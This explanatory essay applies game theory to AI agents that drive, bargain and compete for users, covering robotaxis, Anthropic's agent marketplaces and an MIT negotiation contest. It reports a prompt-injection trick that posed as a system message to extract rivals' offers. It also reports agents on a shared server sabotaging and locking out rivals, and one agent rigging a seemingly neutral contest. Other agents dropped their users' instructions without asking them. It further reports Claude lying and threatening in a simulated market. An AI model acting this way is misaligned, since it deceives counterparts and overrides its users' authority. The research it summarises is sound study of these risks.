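Deciding in advance can also make people more considerate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent. The agent follows the plan they set beforehand, so they can't react in anger to what the other side does. Maya might choose a gentler setting for her agent at home than she would in the car, facing Leo's headlights.

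### When others cannot see the setting

Personal agents generally don't display their instructions, which removes much of the advantage. If Leo's agent can't tell what Maya has chosen, her choice can't change what it does. Setting her agent never to yield is then the same as deciding to press, and the users face the original game again, where pressing is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 9 of the others press.

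Economists call this strategic delegation, which means sending someone else to play a game in order to do better in it. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that a contract with an agent does not work as a commitment when outsiders cannot see it, provided everyone knows that the contract can solve the usual problems of delegation, such as getting the agent to make an effort. Under that condition, hidden contracts leave the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. Katz added that the condition typically fails, and that terms meant only to motivate an agent may then commit it by accident. This exception may matter less for software, which does not need a bonus to make an effort.

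In the game of chicken, bullying is possible even if the set of outcomes doesn't change, because "Maya goes and Leo waits" was already one of the equilibria. If people came to believe that a certain make of car never yields, they would wait for it. Its owners would then have good reason to set their cars never to yield, so the belief would persist even though nobody had seen the setting.

Seeing the setting imperfectly may not be enough either. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of moving first. An observer who already feels sure what the first mover has done will dismiss contrary evidence as an error and respond as before. On the bridge, Maya might still get her way, but she could no longer rely on choosing first to get it.

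Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found a way hidden instructions can still work. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, worth 5 to the proposer and 1 to the responder, or a high offer, worth 1 to the proposer and 5 to the responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting alone accepts the low offer, since 1 is better than 0, so the proposer makes it. But the responder can first hire an agent, who may be "tough" and refuse low offers or "weak" and accept any offer. If the proposer can see that the agent is tough, the proposer makes the high offer.

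When the proposer knows only that the responder has an agent, the high offer is the better choice if the proposer thinks there is at least a 4/5 chance that the agent is tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should think so, because nobody would pay for a weak agent who gets no more than the responder could get alone.

This argument assumes that hiring an agent is costly and deliberate. Most people who use Muse or take a robotaxi do so for convenience, so meeting their agents reveals little about how tough those agents are.

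*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) likewise describes cases in which hidden delegation benefits the person who delegates. The benefit depends on whether the agent is given incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to find out. On the road, the benefit seems most likely to come from repetition. Leo cannot read the setting of a single car, but after fifty encounters he will have a fair idea of how that company's cars behave. A passenger who meets strangers only once gets no such reputation from a private setting.

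Making settings public would not necessarily lead to more bullying. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that in games where everyone knows the agents' contracts, any outcome that cannot be improved for one party without hurting another can become the only equilibrium. People could also use public settings to commit both agents to obeying the light.

### Cars that pedestrians can count on to stop

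The first robotaxis were in the opposite position to Maya's car, because people could be fairly sure the robotaxis would yield. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) used the game of chicken to work out the consequences. Pedestrians usually let cars go first today, even where pedestrians have the right of way, because they would come off far worse in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian who leaves it enough room to brake can step out whenever they like. In the bridge game's terms, the pedestrian gets 2 and the passenger gets 0 at every crossing.

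Millard-Ball expected this to slow automated cars so much in dense cities that many trips would shift to walking and cycling. He wrote in the paper that, for a passenger, it would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) describes another possibility, that people go on driving themselves to keep their advantage over pedestrians. Companies still had a strong reason to make their cars cautious. Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for any collisions involving their vehicles, according to Maclean's *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*.

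Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, quantify a similar prediction for cyclists. In their model, a cyclist at a zebra crossing can tell whether the approaching car is automated. The cyclist always rides across in front of an automated car, because it always stops, but yields to a human driver about 94% of the time. That percentage depends on payoffs that Michieli and Badia chose, but the direction of the result is the same as Millard-Ball's.

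Results from experiments with real people are less uniform. In the most direct test, Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people each cross the path of a small automated vehicle 20 times. The vehicle did not always give way, because at each step its software chose randomly between full and half speed, with probabilities from a game of chicken spread over many rounds. Soni and Fox wanted to solve what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that always yields gets stuck because people learn to walk in front of it. A vehicle that usually yields but might not gives pedestrians a reason to wait.

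The participants won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle won 43%. Participants became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicted. The model fitted best if a clash was as bad for them as a 3-second delay, which is very low for being hit by a car. But the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take tiny steps, and a person on board could cut the power. A clash in the model could also mean an uncomfortably close pass. Millard-Ball's mechanism appeared on a very small scale when the operator made three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

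Other results suggest that many people are wary of automated vehicles. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) had 10 participants meet a vehicle on a fixed track. Some consistently stopped for it, while others ignored its path even when it gave a warning. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) used a computer model to generate near-crashes. In these, pedestrians yielded more often to automated cars than to human-driven ones, perhaps because they were unsure what the automated cars would do. This counts against Millard-Ball's prediction for now, but pedestrians could grow bolder as the cars become familiar.

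Reports of how human drivers treat self-driving cars also conflict. Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, told Semiconductor Engineering around 2018 that "You can bully self-driving cars", for example by edging into their lane until they move over. In the same article, Bryan Salesky, who ran the self-driving company Argo AI, said that people treated its test cars like any other vehicle. But Salesky had a product to promote, and the test cars had two staff members inside.

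### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since made its cars yield less readily. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, demonstrated the change to a newspaper during a ride.

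Bindley (2025) collected more examples that December in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in San Francisco, and a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Another left a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

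The change fits the theory that a car which always yields will do badly among people who know it does, but it is weak evidence that pedestrians had been exploiting the cars. Ludwick's own example was a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, where no one was trying to make the car yield. The car can now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would. At the crosswalks, the cars took space that pedestrians had already left, so they were not refusing to yield.

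Passengers seem to have gained from the new driving style. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent rider, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, where one had once been stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now rides there happily. Schreiber preferred the old style. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driving and doesn't isolate the effect of the new style.

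### Who chooses how the car drives

Waymo decides through software updates how boldly its cars drive. In a game of chicken, a company that controls a whole fleet has more reason to yield than a person who controls one agent. If Waymo told every car never to yield, its cars would block one another whenever they met. Waymo would also have to answer to the city for all of them and could lose its permission to operate. A single passenger who could choose "never yield" would save a few seconds per trip and bear only a small part of the ill will towards the fleet.

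However, unlike cars serving separate users, a fleet's cars could settle right of way among themselves by a shared rule and be assertive only toward outsiders. They also share a reputation, so a company could gain from hidden assertiveness in a way that one passenger could not.

In Jansen's scheme, the passenger would choose the driving style instead. Jansen suggests separating how an agent talks to its user from what it may do on the road, to guard against users manipulating it. Some users will look for a way around such limits. In 2018, US regulators ordered a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a device that reduced a Tesla's reminders to drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel.

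Millard-Ball also anticipated trouble from owners' instructions. Automated cars might cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake. Or a spectator leaving the Super Bowl might tell her car to creep around the block so that it reaches the kerb when she does. One car doing this would be a nuisance, but 70,000 would bring the area to a standstill.

### People without an agent

Schelling imagined a population in which only members of a certain cult can bind themselves by saying "cross my heart". If everyone knows who belongs, the members have the advantage in every bargain with outsiders. A pedestrian who meets a car with a visible never-yield setting is in the outsider's position, because the pedestrian can always step back and the car's agent can count on that. The traffic light gave each user 0 half the time and 2 the other half, but a person who keeps meeting committed agents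 gets 0 at every crossing.

Signals that only agents can receive have a similar drawback. A light on a post works for everyone who can see it, but if Maya's and Leo's cars agree by radio on who crosses the bridge first, someone walking across it won't know what they agreed.

The theory is less clear about whether physical weakness makes things worse for pedestrians. Soni and Fox note that in an extended version of their model, a car facing a weaker pedestrian yields less often and so wins more. The one-round game on the bridge gives the opposite result. If a collision counts as a loss of 99 for the pedestrian instead of 8, the car has to press only 1 time in 100 to keep the pedestrian indifferent between pressing and yielding, though few pedestrians would want to rely on that calculation for their safety. In the computer-generated near-crashes, pedestrians yielded 73.6% of the time when they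 were slow and the automated car was fast, so older people and others who walk slowly may well do most of the waiting.

Cautious cars favour people on foot whether or not they have an agent, and city governments can strengthen or remove that advantage. Millard-Ball writes that planners could put up fences, remove crosswalks and punish jaywalking, or they could create more streets for pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edge of the district. Michieli and Badia changed the law in their model to give cars the right of way and fine cyclists who cross anyway. Before the change, a cyclist gained 20 by riding across in front of a stopped car. With a fine of 15, the equilibrium reversed, and the cyclists waited while the automated cars drove on.

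## Agents with opposed instructions: bargaining and escalation

Agents bargaining over a price know less about each other than agents whose cars meet at a narrow bridge, where each knows the other wants to go first. The buyer has a highest acceptable price and the seller has a lowest one, but neither agent knows the other side's limit, and each can gain by misstating its own. If both misstate their limits convincingly, they can miss a sale that would have helped both users.

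### A used bike and two secret limits

Nadia's agent is selling her used bike, and Omar's agent is trying to buy it for him. Each agent knows its own user's limit, but knows only that the other user's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both agents name a price at the same moment. If Omar's bid is at least as high as Nadia's ask, he buys the bike at the price halfway between them. Otherwise there is no sale. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of split-the-difference auction in 1983.

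If both agents named their users' true limits, every sale worth making would take place. But honesty is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Nadia's agent is honest and Omar's limit is $60. If his agent is honest too, he gains $9 per meeting on average. If it bids $40 instead, he gets the bike less often but pays less, and he gains $12 on average. Nadia's agent has a similar reason to ask for more than her limit.

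Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both agents adjust their prices by a simple formula. Write *v* for Omar's limit and *c* for Nadia's:

- Omar's agent bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12.
- Nadia's agent asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

Nadia's asks are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A bid of *b* in that range succeeds with probability 3/2 × (*b* − 1/4), and when it does, Omar pays 3*b*/4 + 1/16 on average. His expected gain is therefore 3/2 × (*b* − 1/4) × (*v* − 3*b*/4 − 1/16). This is greatest when *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so his agent cannot improve on the formula. A similar calculation shows that Nadia's agent cannot improve on its formula either.

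With these formulas, the bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. If Omar's limit is $60 and Nadia's is $40, his agent bids $48.33 and hers asks for $51.67. There is no sale, although any price between $40 and $60 would have left both users better off. If Omar's limit were $70, his agent would bid $55 and he would get the bike for $53.33.

To find the total loss, let *x* be the gap between the limits when Omar's is higher. Gaps of size *x* occur with density 1 − *x*, so the possible gains average ∫*x*(1 − *x*)d*x* from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or $16.67 per meeting. Starting the integral at 1/4 gives the gains the users actually get, which are 9/64, or $14.06, and 27/32 (about 84%) of what was possible. The agents miss 7 of every 16 sales worth making, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

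The same auction has worse equilibria. If both agents expect $50 to be the only price the other will accept, they trade only when Omar's limit is above $50 and Nadia's is below it, and the users get 3/4 of the possible gains. If each agent expects the other to name a price too extreme to accept, they never trade.

### Why no procedure saves every deal

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that changing the bargaining procedure cannot fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a sale is worthwhile. Both parties care only about their own expected gain. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium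 with all of these properties:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever the item is worth to them.
- No outsider puts in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, no procedure without outside money obtains more than 27/32 of the possible gains. Nadia's and Omar's agents are already doing as well as any pair of self-interested bargainers could.

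Outside money can remove the reason to lie. Suppose that whenever Omar bids more than Nadia asks, he pays what she asked and she receives what he bid. Neither user's own number then affects the price they pay or receive, so neither agent gains by lying. But if Omar bids $60 and Nadia asks for $40, someone else has to supply the other $20, which is the entire gain from the sale. The average cost is $16.67 per meeting, and in this example no smaller subsidy would work.

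Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically by searching and negotiating for people. Many sales that are now too much trouble could then be worth attempting. But the loss described by the theorem remains even when haggling is free. The theorem covers any exchange of messages, however long, so a faster channel between the two agents would not remove the loss.

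The loss can be avoided or reduced when the theorem's conditions don't hold. If everyone knew that Nadia's limit was below $40 and Omar's was above $60, both agents would always accept a fixed price of $50. The loss also shrinks quickly when there are many buyers and sellers of similar bikes, because one agent's bluff then hardly moves the price. Agents that can search a whole city's listings in a minute make such large markets more likely for ordinary goods, though not for unusual ones.

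A neutral program could also arrange every worthwhile sale if users told their agents their true limits and the agents demonstrably passed those limits on. But Omar could falsely tell his agent that his limit is $40. He and Nadia would then face the original problem when instructing their agents, as Ana and Ben did with their restaurant tables.

Commitment can help the user whose agent makes it while reducing the two users' combined gain. If Nadia's agent could bind itself to a single take-it-or-leave-it price, her average gain per meeting would rise from $7.03 to $8.33, but Omar's would fall from $7.03 to $4.17. Together they would get 75% of the possible gains instead of 84%.

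### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how agents bargain over real belongings. For a week, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel, and they closed deals without checking with their users first. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

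The researchers had secretly run four versions of the market at once, and only one determined who got what. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The researchers could then compare how the same person, selling the same things, did with each model.

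| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per user | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, but possibly by chance |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| User's satisfaction, on a 7-point scale | 0.2 points higher, but possibly by chance |

These price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. However, the estimates compare completed deals, which were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding promising buyers, part of its advantage came from finding them rather than from haggling.

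The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4, so the employees' rankings are more informative. Before learning which market was real, they ranked their results from all four. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A user of Muse or Dots sees only one set of results and would find the difference even harder to notice.

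Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Items from sellers who gave aggressive instructions sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices these sellers had chosen. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less. However, this was a friendly market among coworkers. One employee asked his agent to be nice because he did not want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler.

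### Trading books without money

Nine months later, Anthropic published a more controlled version, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that 201 employees took part. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

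The employees also ranked ten books themselves. Given two of these books, an agent correctly predicted its user's preference 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about their users.

The theory assumes that Nadia's and Omar's agents each know their own user's limit exactly. An agent that has to guess can miss deals its user would like and make deals its user regrets. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one the employee already owned.

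According to Clubic, half of the agents in the experiment had instructions to be "ruthless", while the others also had to try to make sure that everyone went home with a book. These cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but their users lost very little in this market, since ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher. By comparison, agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku.

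The scores came from Claude's own ranking of the books, so they measure how well an agent got what it thought its user wanted. If that ranking is often wrong, users may not get the full advantage of a stronger model.

### Warm and ruthless agents at MIT

Instructions made more difference in a competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran for negotiating agents. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent then negotiated with every other. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports more than 180,000 negotiations in total. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of them, explains the method in detail.

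The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The chair sale involves only price, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The rental agreement and the job offer involve several issues, so both sides can gain by conceding on different ones. For example, a tenant who badly needs to move in early might accept a longer lease in return, which suits a landlord who dislikes searching for tenants.

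Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being assertive and focused on one's own interests). Warm agents reached deals more often. They got less from each deal, but in negotiations over several issues, their extra deals more than made up for that. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value together with the other side. They were not clearly better or worse at reaching deals.

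In the bike auction, an agent faces the same trade-off. A higher ask brings Nadia more if Omar's agent accepts, but it makes a sale less likely. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to win by ruthless tactics, pushed too hard, and other agents routinely walked away. "Therapist 2.0" did well by combining warmth with dominance. It was told to build rapport above all, then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible from the deal.

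The researchers did not assign warmth at random. Participants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that warmth itself produced the extra deals. The results also come from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which every agent in the earlier analysis used.

That shared model may also explain why instructions mattered so much more here than in Anthropic's markets, since only instructions could set the agents apart. The participants also had five days to test and refine their final versions, while Project Deal's agents relied on one short interview. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions to their agents did affect the results.

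### Tricking the other agent

"Inject+Voss", one of the most successful agents at MIT, won by manipulating its opponents with a trick that security researchers call prompt injection. It sent the other agent a message disguised as an instruction from the system running the negotiation, asking for three offers, from an opening offer to a best and final one, and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss then pressed for the terms they had revealed. In the earlier analysis, it got more for itself than any other agent, but its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%.

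A human negotiator would be unlikely to fall for such a message. Vaccaro and colleagues report that its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, and they suggest that similar techniques may already be influencing commercial products. The competition's overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to prepare thoroughly before each negotiation. In the earlier analysis, the winning instructions also included safeguards to keep opponents from reading the agent's plans.

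Newer models are harder to deceive in at least one setting. In a test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. But an agent in that test could identify the lying scout by comparing overlapping reports, whereas Nadia's agent has no second source for Omar's limit.

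### Creating value or shifting it

Much of what a stronger agent gains for its user comes from someone else. In Project Deal, the buyer paid the extra $2.68 that an Opus seller received. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, although these averages cover different items.

The two extra deals per Opus user could be new value, or they could be deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made, since everyone was after the same items. The second explanation better fits the number of deals in each market. The real market, in which every agent ran on Opus, produced 186, while the other three averaged about 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. This comparison is crude because it counts deals without measuring what they were worth to the people involved.

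The MIT competition provides better evidence that skill can create value. In the earlier analysis, the winning agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the top 1% for the total value of its deals and the top 7% for its own share, and its opponents rated the experience highly. It did this partly by working out in advance how much each issue mattered. That lets an agent find concessions that matter little to its user and help the other side a lot, which isn't possible when the two sides are negotiating only a single price.

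Manipulation can increase the total gain from a negotiation while shifting gains from one person to the other. In the auction, Nadia and Omar each gain $7.03 per meeting on average. Suppose Omar's agent tricks Nadia's into revealing her limit, then offers slightly more. Every worthwhile sale goes through, including the one that failed when the limits were $60 and $40. The average total gain rises from $14.06 to $16.67, but Omar gets nearly all of it and Nadia almost nothing. Counting only completed deals would make this look like an improvement.

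Some bargaining creates little value. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist's Muse agent offers to phone the columnist's internet provider, ask for the retention department, and negotiate a lower bill. If the provider agrees, the columnist gains what the provider loses. The columnist warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. For example, suppose an agent costs its user $5 and saves $15, and the provider then spends $5 on an agent that wins the $15 back. The bill is the same as before, and each side is $5 poorer. Neither side can safely stop using its agent, because the side without one would lose $15.

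The price of good agents therefore matters. OpenAI offers Dots only to subscribers on two of its paid plans, and Meta charges for using Muse beyond a free allowance, as Clubic notes. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, told the Financial Times that agents could help people who have never had the time or money for a negotiator. But she warned that agents could widen existing inequalities in bargaining power if wealthier people get the best ones first.

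### Three agents and one server

When a negotiation over a bike fails, both users keep what they had. The agents in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 had no such fallback, because only one of them could carry out its instructions.

Three copies of the same model each had their own virtual machine and access to a shared server. Each had instructions to rewrite the program on that server in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each of several Claude models.

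All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work while protecting their own. Agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own software as a rival's. One agent running on Claude Mythos Preview considered removing its rivals' access, noted that this could harm real colleagues, and weighed that risk against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

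The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When agents running on Opus 4.8 or one of the Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

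The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then undid its win and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force sooner.

To reach a truce, the agents had to realise that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. They often removed their harmful code, left notes explaining or apologising for what they had done, and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. The agent that had been assigned Rust expected to win, and looked for measures that would favour Rust while appearing neutral. The other two accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

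The server could run only one version, so at least two of the three users had to be disappointed. A fair contest may well be the best way to choose which two, but the users had not agreed to one. If Omar's agent gave up a bike because another buyer's agent had proposed a contest, he might reasonably ask why it had not checked with him first. According to Clubic, one question Anthropic is considering for its planned negotiating norms is when an agent should go back to its user.

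### Rivals that are not copies

Agents acting for different people could easily come into conflict. Two agents that keep undoing each other's changes to a shared calendar may each conclude that the other is malicious, when both are following reasonable instructions. Explaining those instructions to each other early would help, and agents can do this even when they work for different users.

Calling in a human is harder when agents serve different people, because Nadia can stop her own agent but not Omar's. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms.

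The agents in the experiment were also evenly matched, which makes a truce more attractive. Suppose the winner's user gets 9 and the others get 0, while a fight that never ends leaves each user with −3. If three agents agree to pick the winner at random, each user expects 3. If they are equally strong and fight, with probability *u* of never settling, each user expects 3(1 − *u*) − 3*u* = 3 − 6*u*, so picking at random is better whenever there is any risk of deadlock. But if one agent is strong enough to win half of the fights that do end, its user expects 4.5(1 − *u*) − 3*u* = 4.5 − 7.5*u*. This is more than 3 when *u* is below 1/5, so that user may prefer to fight.

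Copies of one model may also find it easier to agree on what counts as a fair contest, but models in Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game coordinated worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. Still, the 98% figure comes from Mythos 5 dealing with itself, and a Muse agent facing a Dot could behave quite differently.

The experiment is more alarming than most everyday settings because each of the three agents could lock the others out of the server. An agent booking a restaurant table normally cannot cancel another customer's booking, so it has fewer ways to escalate. The closest everyday equivalents are probably shared documents, family accounts and calendars that several people's agents can edit.

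Developers could train agents to stand up to rivals, but that has its own dangers. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in a simulated market. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

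## Crowding: when many agents make the same choice

Agents can leave one another's users worse off without any contact when too many of them pick the same road, queue or restaurant. Game theorists model this with congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources that become slower or more expensive as more players use them. Crowding can happen because agents ignore the delays they cause for other people, or because similar agents react to the same information in the same way.

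### A wide road and a narrow one

Suppose 1,000 automated cars are leaving a stadium for the same motorway and can take either of two roads. The wide road takes 1 minute however many cars use it. The narrow road takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* cars use it, so it takes almost no time when few cars use it and 1 minute when all 1,000 do. The economist Arthur Pigou described a similar pair of roads in 1920.

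The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so an agent trying to get its passenger there quickly has no reason to avoid it. If all 1,000 agents choose it, every trip takes 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium because a car that switched to the wide road alone would still take 1 minute.

With *x* cars on the narrow road and the rest on the wide one, the total travel time in minutes is (1000 − *x*) + *x*²/1000. This is smallest when *x* is 500, with the cars on the wide road spending 500 minutes between them and those on the narrow road 250, for a total of 750. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium when each party chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1000/750, or 4/3.

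The waste comes from delays that no agent counts. When 500 cars are on the narrow road, one more car slows each of them by a thousandth of a minute, or half a minute in total. The passenger who switches to that road saves about half a minute. Each further switch delays the others by more than it saves the passenger.

The best split makes no car slower than in the equilibrium, because cars on the wide road still take 1 minute and the others take 30 seconds. But the split isn't stable, since any car on the wide road could save time by switching to the narrow one. If the cars took turns on the narrow road, each would average 45 seconds. A congestion charge on the narrow road could also maintain the split.

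Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that selfish routing takes at most 4/3 of the best possible total travel time in any road network where each road's delay is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic, and each car is a negligible share of the total. Real delays often rise more steeply as a road fills up. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) note in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* that researchers have proposed delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic, which raises the limit to about 2.15. Pigou's roads reach that limit too. If the narrow road took (*x*/1000)⁴ minutes, selfish agents would still spend 1,000 driver-minutes, but the best split would put 669 cars on it and take only 465.

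Monnot and colleagues estimated the ratio for real journeys, using sensors that students in Singapore carried to school. The students' trips took 1.11 to 1.22 times as long as the quickest trips Google's trip planner offered, and car trips alone took 1.40 to 1.94 times as long. The comparison is rough because the planner finds the best route for one traveller, not the best arrangement for all of them.

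### A shortcut that makes every trip longer

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everyone down. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a version of his road network with 18 drivers and two routes. Each route has one road that costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it, and another that always costs 210. In equilibrium, 9 drivers take each route, and each driver's total cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

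A new free link now lets drivers use both crowdable roads and skip both fixed ones. A driver who takes it replaces a fixed road that costs 210 with a crowdable one that costs at most 180, so taking it is better whatever the others do. All 18 drivers take the link, and each pays 180 + 180 = 360. A driver who went back to an old route alone would pay 390.

Closing the link would bring everyone back to 300, but rationing it would do slightly better. If only two drivers used it, they would be at 200 each and the other 16 would be at 310 each, lowering the total from 5,400 to 5,360.

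In a 2009 laboratory experiment with 18 people, an average of 14.8 took the link. Goodyear and colleagues repeated it with agents running on GPT-4o, and the average ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on how they presented the results of earlier rounds. In three of the four set-ups where they told each agent how much it would have saved on its best alternative route, more than 17 agents took the link. Better feedback helped each agent choose well for itself but pushed the group towards the worse outcome.

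The paradox also occurs outside laboratories. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites observations of it in New York, Boston and Seoul.

### What navigation apps did to traffic

Navigation apps are the closest thing to a large trial of personal agents on the road, because they give millions of drivers routes that suit each of them individually. According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), most people stuck to freeways and main roads before the apps, and only a few knew the back streets.

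Some neighbourhoods suffered when many drivers learned the same shortcuts. In Brookhaven, a suburb of Atlanta, traffic on some residential streets rose by 45,000 cars a day, the NZ Herald reports. *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018) describes how Leonia, New Jersey, decided to keep outside drivers off its side streets after some residents could not get out of their driveways. Rose-Margaret Itua, an engineering professor in the San Francisco Bay Area, told KALW (2017) that she had stopped taking detours because everyone else was stuck on them too.

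It is hard to say how much of this the apps caused. A Brookhaven councilman said the apps had not created the traffic, only shown drivers other ways through it. The Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) makes a similar point about Los Angeles, where the population and economy had been growing. Waze told the newspaper it had seen no data showing unusually heavy use of any one residential street.

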